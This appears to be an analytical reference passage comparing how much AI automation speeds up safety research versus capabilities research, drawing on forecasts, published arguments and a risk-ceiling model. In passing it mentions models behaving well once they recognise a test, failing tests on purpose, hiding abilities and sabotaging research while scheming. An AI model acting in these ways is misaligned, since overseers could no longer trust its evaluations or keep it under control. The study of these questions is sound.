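Some of the data needed to compare safety and capabilities teams already exists. Mowshowitz's quotations show that METR had access to self-reported uplift by team, and to counts of code and pull requests for some research teams. If Anthropic published the survey results for safety and capabilities teams side by side, outsiders could see whether staff perceive a difference in uplift. This comparison would have the weaknesses of self-report, and the two kinds of team might misjudge their progress in different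 ways.

The doubling in capabilities can't substitute for the missing figure either. Suppose researchers in both fields are 12 times as productive, and labour accounts for half of progress in capabilities software but 80% in an area of safety research that needs few chips. Software progress would become 3.5 times as fast and the safety work 7.3 times as fast. If the safety researchers also had to wait for a few experts to check each result, that advantage could disappear.

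A company could measure the difference by keeping comparable records for projects of both kinds.

| Record | What it would provide |
|---|---|
| Dates of each step in projects finished before heavy use of AI | The unautomated share *f*, once the company knows which steps AI speeds up |
| The same dates for similar projects now | The speedup *S* |
| The reason for each wait: a person, chips or an earlier result | What currently limits each field |
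| Expert grades, given without knowing how much AI did | Whether the faster work is as good |

Similar projects would be hard to find, because people choose different questions once AI makes some of them easier to answer. A company could avoid this problem by giving new teams old questions whose answers it never published, much as Kirgis and colleagues did with agents. METR's fixed-task design could also work with one safety task and one capabilities task, if the measured time included everything up to independent experts accepting the result.

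The reasons for waiting matter as much as the speedups. Suppose a capabilities project and a safety project each used to take 60 days and now take 30. In the capabilities project, 20 of the 30 days are spent waiting for training runs and three waiting for people. In the safety project, five are spent waiting for training runs and 18 waiting for people. Both have an *S* of 2, so a survey of speeds would show no difference between them. If AI made all the remaining work instant and the waits stayed the same, both projects would take 23 days. More chips could then shorten the capabilities project much further, but the safety project would need more reviewers, or a test good enough to replace some of them.

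## Safety and capabilities research compared area by area

No company has published records like these, so comparing the two fields still requires judgement. The comparison is more informative when it divides each field into areas. Making training cheaper and teaching a model new skills are both capabilities research, but they have different slow steps, and safety research is at least as varied.

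### A forecast for ten areas

Jan Wehner has forecast the order in which ten areas of AI research will reach a tenfold speedup, meaning one year brings as much progress as ten years would with today's tools. He rated each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with higher ratings where he expects AI to help sooner, and took a weighted average. The table shows the three most heavily weighted factors and the overall score from all seven.

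| Area | Clear feedback (weight 2.5) | Little need for computing power (2.5) | Engineering more than insight (1.5) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools) | 7.5 | 6.6 | 7.5 | 7.35 |
| Training and inference efficiency | 9.1 | 5.3 | 6.2 | 7.09 |
| Data generation | 6.0 | 3.9 | 8.9 | 6.22 |
| Post-training methods | 7.4 | 4.4 | 6.8 | 6.21 |
| *Tests for dangerous capabilities* | 3.6 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 5.93 |
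| *AI control (limiting the harm an untrustworthy model can do)* | 4.4 | 8.1 | 6.1 | 5.78 |
| *Interpretability* | 3.9 | 7.9 | 4.6 | 5.53 |
| Pre-training methods | 7.5 | 2.1 | 6.1 | 5.37 |
| *Scalable oversight (supervising work that people can't easily check)* | 3.9 | 6.8 | 5.0 | 4.76 |
| *Alignment theory* | 1.4 | 10.0 | 1.5 | 4.04 |

The safety areas are in italics. The other four factors are short tasks (weight 1.0), companies' incentive to automate the area (0.5), a low risk of sabotage by a scheming AI (0.4) and plenty of existing data (0.2). The capabilities areas average 6.45 and the safety areas 5.21, so Wehner expects most capabilities areas to reach the tenfold speedup first. Pre-training is the exception because a shortage of chips severely limits it.

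Wehner spent about a week on the forecast and combined his own ratings with those of three AI models. He warns that the result is sensitive to the weights. Clearer feedback adds 1.18 points to the capabilities areas' lead in average score, but safety research's smaller need for chips removes 1.05. Raising the weight on the need for chips from 2.5 to 5.4 would give the two fields the same average.

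A weighted average also lets a strength make up for an unrelated weakness. Alignment theory gets almost three-quarters of its score from needing few chips, which is little help if nobody can tell whether the theory is right. If an area's lowest rating on the three main factors sets its pace instead, scaffolding and efficiency still come first and alignment theory last, but AI control ties with post-training.

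### Two missing factors

Wehner left out how well the work in each area divides among many researchers and where it has to wait for people. This example adds both factors, each with a weight of 2.5 and invented ratings.

| Area | Ease of dividing the work | Freedom from human gates | Wehner's score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 8 | 6 | 5.9 | 6.3 |
| Post-training methods | 5 | 6 | 6.2 | 5.9 |
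| Pre-training methods | 5 | 4 | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| Alignment theory | 2 | 2 | 4.0 | 3.3 |

Tests for dangerous capabilities now rank above post-training because a lab can run hundreds of them at once. But if people had to check what most of the results meant, the tests' rating for human gates would fall from 6 to 3, lowering their score to 5.8 and putting them below post-training again. The order in the middle of the ranking therefore depends on factors nobody has measured. Alignment theory stays last under any plausible ratings, especially if its ideas have to be developed one after another.

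### Lermen's argument for a large gap

Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, expects automation to speed up capabilities research much more than alignment research. He gives three main reasons:

- Capabilities research has scores that an agent can try to raise. When a well-known coding benchmark came out in 2024, the best model solved about 20% of its problems, and by early 2026 several solved more than 85%. Properties such as not deceiving people or not seeking power are hard to define, let alone score.
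- A model can't fake the ability to solve a hard problem, but it can behave well because it knows it is in a test. Claude Mythos Preview mentioned being tested in about 1% of transcripts, while probes of its internal activity found signs of this awareness in 29%.
- Alignment research has to settle conceptual questions, such as what it means for a system to be aligned.

Lermen adds that the gap would make the research harder to oversee. He estimates that 10,000 agents could write about a trillion tokens a day, some 10,000 times as much as 1,000 full-time researchers could read. People would need a trustworthy AI to summarise the work, but building one is a goal of alignment research. In an earlier post, *Why I don't believe superalignment will work*, he argued that AI would have to become good at alignment research long before it became dangerous.

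A comment on Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* adds that companies can eventually judge capabilities by revenue, but people have only their own fallible judgement to assess alignment.

*AI Safety Isn't So Unique* argues that the two fields differ less than others claim, because only the final goal of safety research, knowing whether people can safely build superintelligence, is unusually hard to verify. Researchers can judge whether a safety paper is technically correct, or whether a tool works under stated assumptions, about as well as in other fields. Capabilities researchers also have to choose which score to raise, and they too rely on proxies, because they can't wait for the next frontier training run to check every idea.

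This is a good objection to treating all safety research as impossible to check. It applies less well to Lermen's point about tests, because models may change their behavior when they detect a safety test, a problem that doesn't arise when measuring a new training method. The post acknowledges that if models' research taste doesn't improve much, they will probably speed up capabilities research somewhat more than safety research, but it predicts that commercial pressure will improve their taste in both fields.

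Lermen's reasons also mostly concern how easily an agent can tell whether it has succeeded. They don't cover how long the agent has to wait to find out, which can favour safety research.

### Where safety research could be faster

Automated audits and tests for dangerous capabilities start from a finished model, so they can often produce a result within hours. Some safety training also has a short feedback loop. *ReSI* (2026) describes a system in which AI develops safety training for a particular model's weaknesses, and a fixed test determines whether each update is kept. The agents that Chen and colleagues studied also worked with clear scores and half-hour training runs.

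Safety research can also make good use of mediocre data. A commenter on Wehner's forecast pointed out that AI control researchers need many examples of an attacker hiding a flaw in code. These examples are useful even if they would fool only an amateur, whereas a large number of mediocre pre-training ideas is worth very little. Wehner agreed that this favours AI control and data generation.

Another commenter argued that measuring capabilities will become slower as models improve. If a team makes twenty changes in sequence to a model that can already do anything that takes less than a week, it may have to test the model on week-long tasks after each change, and the measurements alone would take twenty weeks. A safety team that can test for its problem in an hour would need only twenty hours for the same number of tests. The commenter made exceptions for work on efficiency, where the model's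 ability stays the same, and for work on pre-training, where the error in predicting text is already a good measure.

However, safety tests are often short because they replace a real test that would be too dangerous to run, so researchers get results sooner but learn less from each test.

Frontier training has the longest waits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists as one of the real bottlenecks in AI research the time it takes to learn whether an algorithmic improvement worked. Large runs may also have to wait for managers' approval, and OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show that safety concerns can stop them. But METR's estimate that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace suggests that these waits haven't prevented rapid progress.

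### Seven areas on four measures

The ratings in this table are this reference's own assessment, not measurements or published estimates.

| Area | Need for human judgement | Ease of checking | Experiment time | Ease of dividing the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety: tests and audits | Medium: people decide what to test for and what the scores mean | Medium: success proves an ability, but a model may fail on purpose | Short: most tests need no training | High: each test can run separately |
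| Safety: fixes for known failures | Medium: people choose the failures and inspect the benchmarks | Medium: scores exist, but a fix may fail in new situations | Short: many fixes need only brief training | High: agents can try different methods at once |
| Safety: interpretability | High: someone has to judge whether an explanation captures what matters | Medium: researchers can alter a model's internals and see if its behavior changes as predicted | Short: many experiments take hours | Medium: people can study parts of a model separately but need shared concepts to combine the findings |
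| Safety: alignment theory | High: people still have to find the right questions | Low: many claims have only arguments to support them | Short: it needs few experiments | Low: later ideas may depend on earlier ones |
| Capabilities: pre-training | High: people make the main choices and approve large runs | High: prediction error is a good score, though gains can vanish at full size | Long: a full-size run can take months | Medium: small runs can go ahead together, but the large run has to combine their results |
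| Capabilities: post-training | Medium: people decide what to reward | High: maths and code have clear scores, though general usefulness doesn't | Medium: a run can take days or weeks | Medium: teams can train separate skills, but the skills may interfere |
| Capabilities: efficiency | Low: the goal is fixed in advance | High: both cost and performance are easy to measure | Short: brief runs can test many changes | High: teams can improve separate parts of the software |

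On these ratings, efficiency should gain the most from automation and alignment theory the least. Safety tests and fixes for known failures could keep up with post-training, because their experiments are shorter and easier to divide, although their results are harder to check. Like safety research, pre-training is limited to some extent by its need for human judgement, because people still make the most important contributions to it. But The Indian Express reports that METR saw signs at Anthropic that fully autonomous work would soon matter more, so the rating for pre-training could change quickly.

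Two other ratings are especially uncertain. Tests and audits will become harder to check if models get better at hiding their abilities, and pre-training will involve much less waiting if small runs become reliable guides to large ones.

### The average or the slowest area

A few slow safety areas could matter more than the average speedup if people need results from all of them. Suppose four areas each need four years of research at the old pace, and AI speeds them up by factors of 10, 8, 4 and 1.5. The full set of safeguards would take 2.7 years, because the slowest area takes that long. The average speedup of about 5.9 would suggest only about eight months.

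Capabilities research seems to depend less on its slowest area than safety research does. If pre-training stalls, a company can still release a better model by improving post-training or scaffolding. But a failure in one part can sometimes ruin the rest of the work, as when bad data spoils a large training run.

Safety probably doesn't need every area, though, because safeguards can partly replace each other. Suppose alignment training has a 20% chance of leaving a model dangerous, and control measures would fail to contain a dangerous model 20% of the time. If the two failures are independent, the chance of both is 4%. But the safeguards might share a weakness, such as relying on tests that the model recognises. If that weakness defeats the control measures in half of the cases where training fails, and they still fail 20% of the time in the other half, the chance of both rises to 12%. Imperfect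 safeguards in two areas can therefore be much better than a safeguard in one, but the benefit is smaller when they share a weakness.

Other uses of AI can also help. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI could forecast when models will be able to assist with chemical or biological weapons, which could help people manage that ability.

Progress in fast areas may also speed up slow ones. Carlsmith hopes that automated experimental research will help with conceptual research. In the example, if better tools raise the slowest area's speedup from 1.5 to 4 after the first year, that area's work takes 1.6 years in total instead of 2.7.

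Some work is necessary whichever safeguards a lab chooses. The main example is the overall safety assessment that Bowkis and colleagues describe. They also consider it hard to supervise decisions about which research directions deserve resources. A lab might manage without a complete theory of alignment, but it still has to judge whether its safeguards are good enough together. If that judgement stays slow, it limits the lab's speed even when work in most individual areas is fast.

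### How fast to advance when safety's pace is unknown

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models what this uncertainty means for the pace of capabilities research. In the model, a lab divides a growing supply of computing power among customers, capabilities research and safety research. A regulator wants to keep the monthly risk of losing control of AI below a ceiling. The regulator also wants to avoid delaying any capability milestone by more than a year, so that a rival can't overtake the lab.

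The numbers come mostly from the AI Futures Project's judgements. At full speed, the lab takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, which multiplies all later risk by *e*^(−*S*). Whether the regulator can keep both promises depends on how quickly *S* grows:

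1. Without safety knowledge, just operating the final model would carry about 57 times the risk that the ceiling allows. The lab therefore needs an *S* of at least ln 57, or about 4.05.
2. If safety research is as productive as Gan's central assumption and gets all the computing power, *S* grows by about 0.236 a month. Reaching 4.05 takes at least 17.2 months.
3. The lab has 30 months, made up of the original 18 and the year of permitted delay. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as assumed (17.2 divided by 30), no schedule can keep both promises.

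This is a minimum, because the lab also needs computing power to develop the model. Gan proposes that the lab spend a year on safety research alone and then follow its original development path a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so capabilities research needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to safety research. This plan keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 times the central assumption. At exactly that level, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, but customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13% of the value of five years of services.

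The regulator has to plan for the lowest safety research productivity it can't rule out, rather than the average. If the lab slows down only as much as the ceiling requires, it delays development by 12 months under the central assumption, 25 months if safety research is half as productive and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. Better evidence about productivity would therefore be valuable. If the regulator could rule out anything below the central assumption, customers would lose only 4.1% of five years of services under the plan of this kind that minimizes their loss.

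Slowing down can increase risk in the model. If safety research achieves nothing, limiting the computing power for capabilities research raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points in one example, because the lab spends longer operating dangerous models. The best time for a pause depends on how much AI helps safety research. If safety research's productivity stays constant and its findings stay useful, a year-long pause works best at the start. If productivity triples as models improve and half of the early knowledge becomes outdated, the best time is about nine months in, although waiting until then reduces the chance of catastrophe by only three percentage points more than pausing at the start.

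These figures are based on judgements, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk. The model also assumes that safety research would go 2.74 times faster with all the chips than with its usual 5%. If human checks held it to its usual pace however many chips it had, the same calculation would give a minimum of 47 months. Fitting the work into 30 months would then require productivity almost 1.6 times the central assumption.

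Gan also treats all safety knowledge as one interchangeable stock. If one essential area instead had to provide the same amount of protection by itself, but was only 0.3 times as productive as the central case assumes, it would need at least 57 months even with all the lab's computing power. Faster progress in the other areas wouldn't shorten that time.
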